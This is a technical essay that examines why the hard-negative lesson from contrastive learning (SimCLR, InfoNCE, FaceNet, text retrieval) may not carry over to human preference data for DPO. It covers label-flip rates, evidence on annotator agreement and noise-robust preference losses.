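# Where the analogy between contrastive negatives and human preference data fails

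## Contrastive learning, preference data and the loss they share

Contrastive learning trains a neural network to place similar things close together and dissimilar things far apart. Preference training takes a language model that can already write and adjusts it towards the answers people like better. Contrastive learning comes mostly from computer vision and search, and preference training comes from work on making chatbots helpful and safe. Both learn from comparisons, though, and they use almost the same loss function, the quantity that training reduces.

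In contrastive learning, a model often learns most from difficult comparisons, where the wrong item closely resembles the right one. The matching formulas are not enough to show that the same is true of preference data, where a language model would have to learn more from two nearly equal answers than from a good answer beside a terrible one. It is a reasonable thing to expect, and several research groups have built methods on it, but it depends on further conditions that are easy to miss until the two methods are compared side by side.

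### Two crops of a photograph

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, a method that trains a network, the encoder, to match crops from the same photograph. A program cuts two random rectangles out of each photograph in a batch, resizes them, distorts their colours and blurs them a little. The encoder turns each crop into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the distance between two embeddings represents how different the crops are. When one crop serves as the anchor, the other crop from the same photograph is the positive, and the crops from every other photograph in the batch are negatives. SimCLR trains the encoder to identify the positive by placing its embedding near the anchor's and the negatives' embeddings far from it. A batch of N photographs gives each anchor one positive and 2(N − 1) negatives,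 or 16,382 negatives at the paper's largest batch size of 8,192.

No one labels the data. The program counts the positive as a match because it cut it from the same picture. The distortions matter because crops of one photograph tend to share a palette. Without colour distortion, a network could match crops by comparing their colours and learn very little about what they show.

Search systems use the same arrangement, with a query as the anchor, a relevant document as the positive and other documents as negatives. Most other documents are unrelated to the query, and the encoder soon has little left to learn from them. Engineers therefore look for hard negatives, which the current encoder places close to the anchor. The pipeline in *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026) retrieves the top-scoring documents for each query and keeps the non-matching ones as hard negatives. It drops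 any that score more than a small margin above the true matches' average, because they may be false negatives, meaning real matches that nobody has labeled.

The usual loss for all this is InfoNCE, from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018); *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) still describes it as the standard contrastive objective. Write s⁺ for the score of the anchor with its positive and s₁⁻, …, sₙ⁻ for its scores with the negatives. In SimCLR a score is the cosine similarity of two embeddings divided by a temperature τ, a constant that stretches or shrinks the differences. Then

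L = −log [ exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + exp(s₁⁻) + … + exp(sₙ⁻)) ]

The fraction is a softmax, the probability that the encoder currently gives to the right choice. The loss falls when s⁺ rises or any negative score drops.

### Two answers to one prompt

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a carpet. The model writes two answers, and a person reads both and marks the better one. The prompt, together with the chosen and rejected responses, is called a preference pair. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song et al., 2024) describes HH-RLHF, a dataset of 170,000 chats in which the assistant gave two replies and a human annotator marked the better one. The language model being trained, which writes the responses, is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

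Learning from such marks requires an assumption about how they arise, usually the Bradley-Terry model (1952). The model assumes that each response has a true reward, an unobserved number for how good it is. Let Δ be the quality gap, the reward of the better response minus that of the worse. The person picks the better response with probability σ(Δ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. This probability is 50 per cent when the gap is 0, 73 per cent when it is 1, and 95 per cent when it is 3. When the person picks the worse response instead, the resulting error in the dataset is called a label flip.

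A reward model is a network that learns to estimate these hidden numbers. It reads a prompt x and a response y and puts out one score, r(x, y). If y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one, the Bradley-Terry loss for the pair is

L = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Developers then use reinforcement learning to move the policy towards responses that score highly, with a penalty for diverging from the reference model π₀, the policy before this training began.

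Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to leave the separate reward model out. Their method, DPO for short, begins from the fact that the penalised problem has a known best answer: π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

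Z(x) would be very expensive to estimate, since it sums over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, and the Bradley-Terry loss turns into the DPO loss:

L = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

A response's reward is now computed from the policy itself. It is β times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability of writing that response to the reference model's.

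### The identity

Give InfoNCE a single negative and divide the top and bottom of its fraction by exp(s⁺):

exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + exp(s⁻)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s⁺ − s⁻))) = σ(s⁺ − s⁻)

With one negative, the contrastive loss becomes −log σ(s⁺ − s⁻), which is exactly the Bradley-Terry loss with similarity scores in place of rewards. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024) also arrives at this loss, starting from an InfoNCE-style loss over K responses, each with a numerical reward. A reward temperature controls how far the best response dominates. As the temperature goes to zero, only the best response still counts as a positive, and with K = 2 the loss becomes the DPO loss.

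The match also holds with more than two candidates. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to a ranking of many items, and the probability it gives to one item coming first is the InfoNCE fraction. In *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) use this to write a version of DPO with one chosen response and several rejected ones. Its loss is the same, term for term, as the one search engines use to train retrievers.

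### The weight on each pair

The analogy is appealing in practice because of the gradient, which determines how strongly each example moves the model. Let m = s⁺ − s⁻ be the predicted margin, the amount by which the model scores the positive example or chosen response above the negative or rejected one. The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −σ(−m), so a training step raises s⁺ and lowers s⁻, both with weight σ(−m).

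A pair with a predicted margin of 3 gets a weight of 0.05, so it hardly changes the model. The weight rises to 0.50 at a margin of 0 and to 0.88 at −2, where the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. The curve is the same for DPO and contrastive learning, except that DPO multiplies the weight by β and contrastive learning divides it by the temperature.

When there are many negatives, InfoNCE pushes each one away from the anchor in proportion to its softmax weight, exp(sₖ⁻) divided by the whole sum. The negatives nearest the anchor get most of the push, so the loss concentrates on hard negatives without anyone having to select them. There is some evidence that this weighting matters. Chen and colleagues compared their softmax loss with a margin loss that lacks the weighting, measuring how accurately a simple classifier could identify image categories from the embeddings. The margin loss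 reached 50.9 per cent accuracy, or 57.5 with moderately hard negatives selected for it, and the softmax loss reached 63.9. The losses differ in other ways too, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to the weighting. For preference data, Rafailov and colleagues report that DPO without its weight can make the language model degenerate.

The analogy looks good so far, because both losses give the most weight to examples that the model currently gets wrong or scores as close. But "hard" here describes the model's scores at a given moment. A preference pair can be hard for the policy and obvious to any reader, because the predicted margin m is small while the quality gap Δ is large. Choosing pairs of nearly equal quality means selecting on Δ, but the formula contains only m.

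A more serious difficulty is that the loss cannot distinguish an informative hard pair from a mislabelled one. Rafailov and colleagues annotate the weight in their gradient with the words "higher weight when reward estimate is wrong", which is true if the label is right. Suppose the policy favours a mediocre carpet answer by 2 and the annotator correctly prefers the other one. The predicted margin is −2, the weight is 0.88, and the update corrects the policy. If the policy instead favours the better answer by 2 and a hurried annotator marks the worse one as preferred, the margin relative to the label and the weight are the same, but the update pushes the policy towards the worse answer.

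If people err as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the gradients from wrong labels cancel those from correct ones on average. Take many pairs with a true gap of 3 and a policy that already has the margin right. About 95 per cent of the labels are correct and have weight 0.05, while about 5 per cent are flipped and have weight 0.95 in the opposite direction, so their total contributions are equal. But when a pair has only one label, no other label on that pair can offset an error, so the correction must come from similar pairs. Contrastive learning has a related problem, since a false negative sits close to the anchor and so receives a large share of the gradient. How often such errors occur, and whether they are concentrated among the hard examples, has to be measured separately for each kind of data.

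### Who has drawn the analogy, and in which direction

Most of the borrowing has been by alignment from contrastive learning. Jin and colleagues map the whole of one field onto the other. In their mapping, the prompt is the query, the set of all possible responses is the library, the language model is the retriever that fetches candidates, and the reward model is the reranker that sorts them. Rejected responses serve as negatives, which they rank by difficulty. The easiest is a random unrelated text, next is an answer to a related prompt, and the hardest is a wrong answer that the model wrote at a low sampling temperature, which keeps it close to the model's most likely wording. They suggest that the hardest negatives may matter most for alignment, but the paper they rely on for this is about training retrievers. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HPS*, also borrow the idea of hard negatives,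 but they define "hard" by closeness in reward instead of closeness between embeddings.

In *Self-Supervised Visual Preference Alignment*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) build DPO pairs without human judges for models that answer questions about images. The model answers once with the original image and once with a distorted copy, and the second answer is used as the rejected one. They write out the one-negative identity and remark that the main difference is how a negative is defined. This difference is bigger than the remark suggests, because distorting an image in SimCLR produces a positive, whereas here it produces the response to be pushed away. The loss doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on two scores and a label, not on how they were obtained.

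The best-developed borrowing in the opposite direction, from preference learning to contrastive learning, is LLaVE, a family of models that embed images and text together. Lan, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVE*, first trained an encoder with plain InfoNCE and examined the five most similar wrong targets for each query. Across eight datasets, their average cosine similarity to the query was only 0.02 to 0.09 below that of the true match, and the encoder was least accurate on the two datasets where the gap was 0.02. To address this, *LLaVE* extends the Bradley-Terry model to many negatives and treats the encoder as both policy and reward model. It multiplies each negative's term in the loss by exp(9 × its similarity to the query), so negatives with a higher "reward" count for more. On SUN397, a set of scene photographs, hard negatives had an average similarity of 0.65 under the plain loss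 and easy ones 0.36, so the extra factor favours the hard ones by about 14 to 1. Plain InfoNCE at the paper's temperature of 0.02 already favours them by about two million to 1. This may explain why the reweighting added only 1.1 points to the average score over 36 datasets, while gathering more negatives from the other processors added 4.5. The reward is the encoder's own similarity score, so the method uses the algebra of preference learning without any human preferences.

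*SemPA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used DPO itself to improve sentence embeddings. For each anchor sentence, the chosen response is a sentence that follows from it and the rejected response is one that contradicts it. On standard tests of sentence similarity, the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model rose from 70.0 with prompting alone to 77.7. DPO works well enough on these pairs, but they are preference pairs only in format, because whether one sentence contradicts another is largely a matter of meaning.

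*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) still uses the analogy, building on earlier interpretations of DPO and GRPO as contrastive objectives. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that scores each sampled answer against others to the same prompt. For a variant of GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards and no clipping of the updates, the paper derives a gradient made of the same chosen-minus-rejected differences as DPO's, but with different positive weights. It concludes that the two methods share an optimization direction. This is true for a single pair. Over a whole dataset, however, the weights determine which pairs dominate the sum, and two sums with different weights can point in different directions. The proof therefore doesn't settle the choice between hard and easy pairs.

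The formula leaves out differences in the label, the source of the negative and the target. In SimCLR, the label records whether a program cut two crops from the same photograph, while a preference label is a person's judgment, and people find it hard to choose between responses of similar quality. SimCLR's negatives are crops of other photographs, which don't depend on the encoder, but a rejected response often comes from the policy itself, and training on it changes what the policy writes next. Finally, SimCLR matches crops only to train an encoder for other uses, whereas a reward model's scores must themselves be higher for better responses. DPO computes its scores from the policy's own probabilities, so changing a score changes how the model writes.

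## Why hard negatives help in contrastive learning

Once an encoder places photographs of lorries far from photographs of cats, another lorry teaches it almost nothing about cats. A fox is more useful, because the encoder can separate it from a cat only by picking up finer details, such as the shape of the muzzle. Hard negatives like this are rare in a random batch. *Synthetic Hard Negative Samples for Contrastive Learning* (Dong, Long et al., 2023) puts their share at about 5 per cent of the queue of stored examples that the widely used contrastive method MoCo keeps for comparison.

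### How temperature divides the push

InfoNCE already gives near negatives more weight, and its temperature τ determines how much more. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, write the share of the total push that goes to negative k as

wₖ = exp(cₖ/τ) / (exp(c₁/τ) + … + exp(cₙ/τ))

where cₖ is the cosine similarity between that negative and the anchor. Suppose an anchor has three negatives with similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and τ is 0.1. Dividing by τ gives 9, 5 and 1, and the exponentials of these are about 8,103, 148 and 2.7. The nearest negative therefore gets about 98 per cent of the push, the middle one 1.8 per cent and the farthest 0.03 per cent. Higher temperatures even this out:

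| Similarity to the anchor | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 98.2% | 60.6% | 47.2% |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 27.2% | 31.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.03% | 12.2% | 21.2% |

Wang and Liu tested whether the concentration matters by removing it. They trained encoders on CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and measured how often a simple classifier predicted the correct category from the embedding. Accuracy was 56.4 per cent with InfoNCE at τ = 0.3, but only 39.3 per cent when all negatives had equal weight, which is equivalent to an infinite temperature. When they kept the equal weights but used only the 4,095 negatives nearest to each anchor, accuracy rose to 55.7 per cent. This is better evidence than SimCLR's comparison of two different losses, because only the set of negatives changed between the two equal-weight runs.

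The temperature can also be too low. On CIFAR100, accuracy fell to 51.8 per cent at τ = 0.07, and the best temperatures across the image sets were 0.2 and 0.3. Wang and Liu attribute the drop to an anchor's nearest negatives, which often show the same kind of object as the anchor. The average similarity between images of the same category was 0.27 at τ = 0.3 but 0.10 at τ = 0.07, so the loss at the lower temperature was breaking up the categories that the classifier later had to find.

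### Choosing harder negatives on purpose

Changing the temperature rescales the positive's score along with the negatives'. In *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020) found a way to adjust the hardness of the negatives alone. They start by defining a good negative as one that belongs to a different class from the anchor but that the encoder currently places nearby.

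The second requirement is the easier one to meet. Let p(x⁻) be the ordinary sampling distribution, under which every image in the dataset is equally likely to serve as a negative. Robinson and colleagues tilt it towards images that resemble the anchor:

q(x⁻) ∝ exp(β · s(x, x⁻)) · p(x⁻)

Here s is the similarity score from the InfoNCE formula and β is the hardness parameter. At β = 0 the sampling is ordinary, and as β rises, nearby images become more likely to be drawn. The first requirement restricts q to images from other classes, which takes a further trick because the images have no class labels.

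In practice the method takes two extra lines of code, which reweight the negatives already in the batch instead of drawing new ones. Each negative's term in the loss becomes proportional to exp((β + 1)s⁻) instead of exp(s⁻). For the three negatives in the table, at τ = 0.5, setting β to 1 raises the nearest one's share of the sum from 61 to 80 per cent.

As β grows without limit, the loss approaches the worst case, in which an adversary always picks the nearest image from another class as the negative. Robinson and colleagues prove that, with a finite number of classes and unlimited negatives, the best encoder under this loss maps every image of a class to a single point. It also spreads these points over a sphere so that the average squared distance from each to its nearest neighbour is as large as possible. For example, four equally common classes on an ordinary sphere would sit at the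 corners of a regular tetrahedron. With an encoder close to this optimum, assigning each image to the nearest class point gives few classification errors. However, the proof assumes that the adversary never picks an image from the anchor's own class.

The gains were substantial on most image sets. With 510 negatives per anchor, accuracy was 7.3 percentage points above SimCLR's on STL10, which has ten categories, and 3 points above it on CIFAR100. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 categories, it rose from 53.4 to 57.0 per cent. Training was also faster on STL10, where the encoder needed 60 passes through the data to match what SimCLR reached in 400. On CIFAR10, the ten-category version of CIFAR100, the gain was slight and disappeared as the number of negatives grew. Dong and colleagues later reran the method with a smaller network and found larger improvements, from 52.0 to 58.7 per cent on CIFAR100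 and from 82.4 to 85.9 on CIFAR10. Hard negatives therefore seem to help reliably, but the size of the gain depends a good deal on the set-up.

Raising β beyond a moderate value did not improve accuracy further and could reduce it, for much the same reason that very low temperatures reduce it.

### False negatives

When a SimCLR anchor shows a cat, images of other cats in the batch are false negatives. About 51 of an anchor's 510 negatives are false if there are ten equally common classes, and about five are false if there are a hundred.

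A small share of false negatives can do a lot of damage because a good encoder places them near the anchor. Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, used the true labels in CIFAR100 to check this. For more than 95 per cent of anchors, the hard examples from the anchor's own class were closer to it on average than the hard examples from other classes. Suppose there are ten classes, τ is 0.5, and images of the anchor's class have a similarity of 0.9 to the anchor and all others have 0.1. The false negatives make up 10 per cent of the batch but get 35 per cent of the weight, which rises to 73 per cent with β = 1.

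Chuang, Robinson and colleagues (2020), in *Debiased Contrastive Learning*, correct for false negatives without identifying any. Let ρ be the share of the dataset that belongs to the anchor's class. The average of exp(s) over random examples, A, is a mixture of the average over the anchor's class, A₊, and the average over all other classes, A₋:

A = ρ · A₊ + (1 − ρ) · A₋

Solving for the part that the loss should contain gives

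A₋ = (A − ρ · A₊) / (1 − ρ)

The method estimates A from the batch and A₊ from the anchor's own positive. The only other quantity it needs is ρ, which can be estimated or tuned. If A is 3, A₊ is 6 and ρ is 0.1, the corrected average is about 2.7. The loss then replaces the sum over its N negatives with N times this average, which has a floor to keep it from becoming negative.

The correction raised accuracy on STL10 by 4.26 points over SimCLR. On ImageNet-100, where only about one random negative in a hundred is false, it raised accuracy from 73.6 to 74.6 per cent over a different contrastive baseline. But it works only in aggregate. Training still pushes each false negative away from the anchor, and the subtraction compensates by strengthening the pull between the anchor and its positive. The correction also uses the same ρ for every anchor, as *Sample-Specific Debiasing for Better Image-Text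 Models* (2023) points out, so it corrects too little for common classes and too much for rare ones. *I-Con* (2025) notes a more technical problem with the subtraction, which is that the InfoNCE fraction is no longer a true probability. Its alternative leaves the fraction alone and changes the target to give the negatives some probability of being matches.

Robinson and colleagues apply the same subtraction to their tilted distribution to approximate drawing negatives only from other classes. On STL10, hard sampling and the correction each beat SimCLR, and the two together did best. But the positive is a second crop of the same photograph, which represents the rest of its class poorly, and errors in the estimate matter more as β rises. To test this explanation, they used labels to choose the positives, so that a cat's positive could be any other cat, and left the negatives unlabelled. Accuracy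 then rose with β until it levelled off. Better positives should raise accuracy at any β, but they would not obviously stop a high β from lowering it. The result therefore supports the view that false negatives had limited how hard the negatives could usefully be.

With a full set of labels, a program can exclude every image of the anchor's class from the negatives. Jiang and colleagues tested contrastive learning on CIFAR100 with and without labels, and with and without hard sampling. Hard sampling raised accuracy from 64.0 to 67.8 per cent without labels and from 71.7 to 75.1 per cent with them, so hard negatives do more than make up for missing labels. Removing the false negatives did not increase the gain much either. On STL10 and TinyImageNet, the gain from hard sampling was less than a point larger with labels than without.

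The hardest negatives can be harmful even when labels are correct, as face recognition had already shown. In *FaceNet*, Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) trained on 100 to 200 million face images of about 8 million people, knowing which images showed the same person. Their loss requires an anchor image to be closer to another image of the same person than to an image of anyone else, by a margin of 0.2 in squared distance. A triplet of anchor, positive and negative that already meets this condition adds nothing to the loss, so the choice of triplets matters a great deal. Searching the whole dataset for the hardest triplets would have been too slow, and Schroff and colleagues expected it to find mainly mislabelled and badly photographed faces, so they searched within batches of around 1,800 images.

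In FaceNet, the very hardest negatives could make the network collapse early in training, so that it gave every face the same embedding. The loss function suggests why. If all faces share one point, the anchor's distances to the positive and the negative are both zero, and each triplet's loss equals the margin, 0.2. That is lower than the loss of any triplet whose negative is closer to the anchor than its positive. FaceNet therefore used semi-hard negatives, which are farther from the anchor than the positive is, but by less than the margin. If the positive lies at a squared distance of 0.5, a negative at 0.6 qualifies. A negative at 0.4 is too hard, and one at 0.9 is too easy because its loss is zero.

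### Cleaning up hard negatives in text search

In text search, people label far fewer matches than exist. For MS MARCO, a standard training set of questions and web passages, assessors looked at a handful of passages per question and marked the relevant ones. All other passages became negatives by default. When engineers collect the top-scoring unmarked passages as hard negatives, they also collect correct answers that no assessor looked at.

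The cheapest remedy is a score threshold, such as the one in the Qwen3-VL pipeline. A common version discards any candidate that scores above 95 per cent of the positive's score. Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, object that this assumes false negatives score that high for every question. They instead had two language models check the candidates, first the inexpensive GPT-4o-mini and then, for the questions it flagged, the more reliable GPT-4o. By the counts in their table, 67 per cent of MS MARCO questions had at least one false negative, although their text gives 56 per cent. In SciDocsRR, a set of scientific papers, the figure was only 3 per cent. Some false negatives were better than the official answer. For a question about when the premier professional ice hockey league was founded, the passage marked as correct gave 1997, the year one of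 its teams, the Minnesota Wild, was established, while a passage labelled as a negative gave the correct answer, 1917.

Thakur and colleagues then trained a small encoder, E5-base, on several versions of the data and tested it on 16 search tasks from the BEIR benchmark. They measured nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant results appear near the top of the first ten. The original data gave 0.508, removing every question with a false negative gave 0.506, deleting only the false negatives gave 0.511, and relabelling them as positives gave 0.515. With a 7-billion-parameter encoder, deleting the false negatives barely changed the score (0.504 to 0.502), while relabelling them raised it to 0.518. Relabelling plausibly does best because a false negative is also a missing positive, and a particularly informative one if the encoder could not easily distinguish it from the marked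 answer.

*ARHN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses an open-source language model, Qwen3-32B, to copy out the part of each passage that answers the question, if any, and then rank these extracts. Passages whose extract ranks above the original positive's become positives. Those that contain some answer but rank lower are dropped from the training set, and only passages with no answer remain as negatives. Of ten hard negatives per question, an average of 1.6 became positives and 2.2 were dropped, so by this standard almost four in ten were not safe to use as negatives.

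| Treatment of the hard negatives | Average BEIR score, E5-base |
|---|---|
| None | 0.508 |
| 95 per cent score threshold | 0.511 |
| Relabelling by Thakur and colleagues | 0.515 |
| Relabelling and dropping by Choi and colleagues | 0.521 |

These gains are small, and differences in training may account for part of them, because the untreated scores match those of Thakur and colleagues to three decimals on all 16 tasks, which suggests that Choi and colleagues reused them. Choi and colleagues' scores for relabelling without dropping are also identical, on every task, to Thakur and colleagues' scores for deleting the false negatives that GPT-4o-mini found. This looks like an error, so it is unclear how much each step contributes. On a larger encoder, the full treatment raised the average from 0.546 to 0.554.

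The checking model also has to be good enough. When Choi and colleagues used the smaller Qwen3-8B, it relabelled or dropped 70% of the hard negatives, and the score fell to 0.501, below the score with the negatives left unchanged. Even the better checkers agree only modestly with people. Measured by Cohen's κ, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, Qwen3-32B scored 0.373 against human judgments, and GPT-4o scored 0.390 in a test by Thakur and colleagues. Both tests drew on questions where the model had already flagged something, so they contain a higher share of difficult cases than usual.

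### What the lesson depends on

In all of this work, the label comes from the way someone built the dataset. Two crops come from the same photograph, two images show the same person, or an assessor marked a passage as relevant to a question. No one has to compare the positive with each negative and decide which is better, as an annotator does with a preference pair, so a hard comparison cannot flip the label. The labels are also mostly right, even in text search. Among the questions where Thakur and colleagues found false negatives, 58 per cent had only one, and MS MARCO supplies 25 hard negatives per question. When most of the near negatives are real ones, concentrating on them helps the encoder more than the false ones hurt it.

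Negatives are also easy to get. A batch of 256 photographs gives each anchor 510 of them without extra labelling, which is why FaceNet can skip the hardest faces and Choi and colleagues can drop a fifth of their passages and still have enough. Negatives come from a fixed pool, which engineers may need to search again as the encoder changes and different passages become hard, but training doesn't alter the passages themselves.

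Contrastive learning produces an embedding with many dimensions (128 in FaceNet), so the encoder can move a fox away from a cat in a few dimensions and leave the two close together in the rest, where both resemble other mammals. On a circle, a hundred evenly spaced classes would be only 3.6 degrees apart, and pushing a class away from one neighbour would bring it closer to the other. In 128 dimensions, all hundred can be slightly more than 90 degrees from one another.

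## How human labelling error grows as the quality gap shrinks

Because an annotator's comparison of two responses is itself the label, whatever makes a pair hard to judge also makes its label less reliable.

### The flip rate that the Bradley-Terry model predicts

Under the Bradley-Terry model the better response wins with probability σ(Δ), so the chance of a label flip is

1 − σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^Δ)

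For quality gaps Δ near zero, the error rate falls almost linearly, as ½ − Δ/4. For large gaps it is close to e^(−Δ), so each extra unit of gap divides it by about 2.7.

The formula follows from a simple model of how people choose, described by Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*. The quality a person perceives in a response is its true reward plus q times a random error, and the person picks whichever response seems better at that moment. If the errors follow a bell-like Gumbel distribution, the flip rate is σ(−Δ/q). The ordinary Bradley-Terry model sets q to 1 for every prompt, but a vague prompt may well have a larger q, because annotators have to guess what the user wanted. Doubling q has the same effect on the flip rate as halving the gap.

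Other mistakes, such as clicking the wrong button, don't depend on the gap. If such mistakes reverse a share ε of all labels, the flip rate becomes ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(−Δ), which never falls below ε.

| Quality gap Δ | Bradley-Terry, q = 1 | Noisier prompt, q = 2 | q = 1 plus 10% random reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% | 48% | 46% |
| 1 | 27% | 38% | 32% |
| 2 | 12% | 27% | 20% |
| 3 | 5% | 18% | 14% |

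In every column, error falls as the gap grows, but at very different speeds. Labels alone cannot distinguish the first two columns because, as Khorasani and colleagues point out, multiplying a prompt's rewards and its q by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. A high flip rate can therefore mean that two responses are close in quality, or that people judge responses to that prompt erratically.

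### How often annotators agree

Nobody observes Δ, so tests of the curve usually substitute the strength of preference that annotators state. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), which describes how Meta trained its chat models, reports how often Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators' labels on held-out pairs. It agreed with 80.7 per cent of labels when the annotator had called one response "significantly better", 67.5 per cent for "better", 60.9 per cent for "slightly better" and 54.7 per cent for "negligibly better" or unsure. If the reward model never made a mistake, these rates would correspond to gaps of about 1.4, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 on the Bradley-Terry curve. But a reward model also errs, probably more often on close pairs, so these numbers mix its errors with the annotators'.

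Comparing people with other people avoids this. In an appendix, Khorasani and colleagues audited HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which annotators rate their preference between two responses from 1 (slight) to 3 (strong) in either direction. They set aside one annotator's vote, kept the case only if the remaining annotators all preferred the same response, and checked whether the withheld vote agreed. It agreed in 96.35 per cent of the 3,236 cases where the others' average strength was 1.5 or less, and in all 3,929 cases where the average was higher.

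Agreement rises with preference strength, as the curve implies, but its levels are implausibly high. The counts match a dataset with exactly three annotators per pair, in which 2,349 pairs were unanimous and 118 had one dissenter. The audit counts three votes from a unanimous pair but only the dissenter's vote from a split pair, so its vote counts understate how often pairs split. Still, only about 5 per cent of pairs had a dissenter. The dataset's makers may have removed pairs with scattered ratings before release. If they dropped every pair whose ratings lay more than two points apart, agreement above 1.5 would have to be perfect, because a dissenter there would be at least three points from one of the other annotators. The audit is good evidence that slight preferences are less reliable than strong ones, but its agreement levels are a poor estimate of how unreliable either is.

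*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a much smaller test of whether people repeat their own judgements. Participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own past questions, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged a total of 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0 per cent of cases. Agreement was 73.9 per cent (34 of 46) where they had originally found one answer much better and 58.6 per cent (17 of 29) where they had found it slightly better. The 15-point difference has a standard error of about 11 points, so it could be due to chance.

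These figures overstate the flip rate, because two noisy labels can disagree when only one is wrong. If each judgment is wrong independently with probability f, the two agree with probability (1 − f)² + f². Agreement of 68 per cent then corresponds to an f of 20 per cent, and the two subgroups to about 15 and 29 per cent. This calculation treats every change as a reversal, although a move to "about the same" also counted as a change. The researchers considered the slight preferences too inconsistent to use and discarded them, whereas someone selecting pairs for hardness would have kept them. They built and tested their reward model on 291 clear preferences out of 673.

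In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) varied how close the responses were in quality without relying on stated strength of preference. Five experts, four of them in computer science, read long research reports from six AI systems and ranked them three at a time, spending 45 to 50 minutes on each set. Two experts ranked every set. They agreed on 73.1 per cent of pairs comparing the systems that finished first and last overall, but on only 55.3 per cent of pairs comparing the top two, one of which was a small model trained to do a similar job to the other.

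These percentages are not directly comparable with the test-retest ones, because the experts could declare ties, and a tie paired with a preference counted as disagreement. Hwang and colleagues write that half credit for such cases would raise overall agreement from 55.0 to 82.9 per cent. That cannot be right, since even half credit for every disagreement would raise it only to 77.5 per cent, but ties clearly account for a good part of the low agreement. Ties are also expected when two reports are about equally good.

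### Why one known proportion is not enough

False negatives are also more common among hard examples, but the debiased contrastive loss can correct for them on average. It needs only the positive, which serves as a sample false negative, and the share of examples in the anchor's class.

Preference data has no separate sample of flipped labels to subtract, and its flip rate changes with a quality gap that nobody observes. Suppose the gaps in a dataset are spread evenly from 0 to 4 and annotators err as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. About 17 per cent of all labels are then wrong, but the rate is 38 per cent in the closest quarter of pairs and 3 per cent in the widest. If a developer keeps only the closest quarter, the error rate more than doubles with the same annotators, so the overall rate no longer applies.

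Checking the labels also works less well for preference data than for text search, because a second annotator of a close pair faces the same difficult choice as the first. A majority of three independent votes cuts the flip rate from 12 to 4 per cent at a quality gap of 2, but only from 45 to 43 per cent at a gap of 0.2.

### Losses that allow for flipped labels

Label flips that follow the Bradley-Terry model cancel out on average in the ordinary loss, so only other errors, such as careless clicks or deliberate tampering, need correction.

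The simplest corrections assume that every label has the same chance ε of such a reversal. Let m be the predicted margin and ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) the usual loss, so that ℓ(−m) is the loss for the opposite label. A method called rDPO, from *Provably Robust DPO* by Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), uses

L = [ (1 − ε) ℓ(m) − ε ℓ(−m) ] / (1 − 2ε)

The rDPO loss, averaged over random label reversals, equals the loss on the clean labels. Like the debiased contrastive loss, it subtracts the expected effect of the errors and rescales what is left. An earlier method, cDPO, adds the second term instead of subtracting it, giving (1 − ε) ℓ(m) + ε ℓ(−m). This is label smoothing, which treats every label as slightly uncertain.

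The two methods have almost opposite effects on training, as Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) show in *When Human Preferences Flip* by comparing their gradients. DPO gives each pair the weight σ(−m). cDPO lowers this by ε, so with ε at 0.2 the push stops once the model is 80 per cent sure of the label and reverses beyond that. rDPO raises the weight by ε/(1 − 2ε), so the push never stops. (Another paper on noisy preferences, discussed below, prints the smoothing formula under the name rDPO, which makes the two easy to confuse.)

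Both methods require a value of ε that is known in advance and is the same for every pair. Suppose accidents reverse 35 per cent of the labels on close pairs and 5 per cent on wide ones, and rDPO uses the average, 20 per cent. After the correction, close pairs still behave as if 25 per cent of their labels were reversed. For wide pairs, the method corrects for more error than there was, and where the right answer is obvious the loss can fall without limit as the margin grows. Debiased contrastive learning has a similar problem when it uses a single class share for every anchor, but with preference data the correction is weakest on the pairs that hardness selection would choose.

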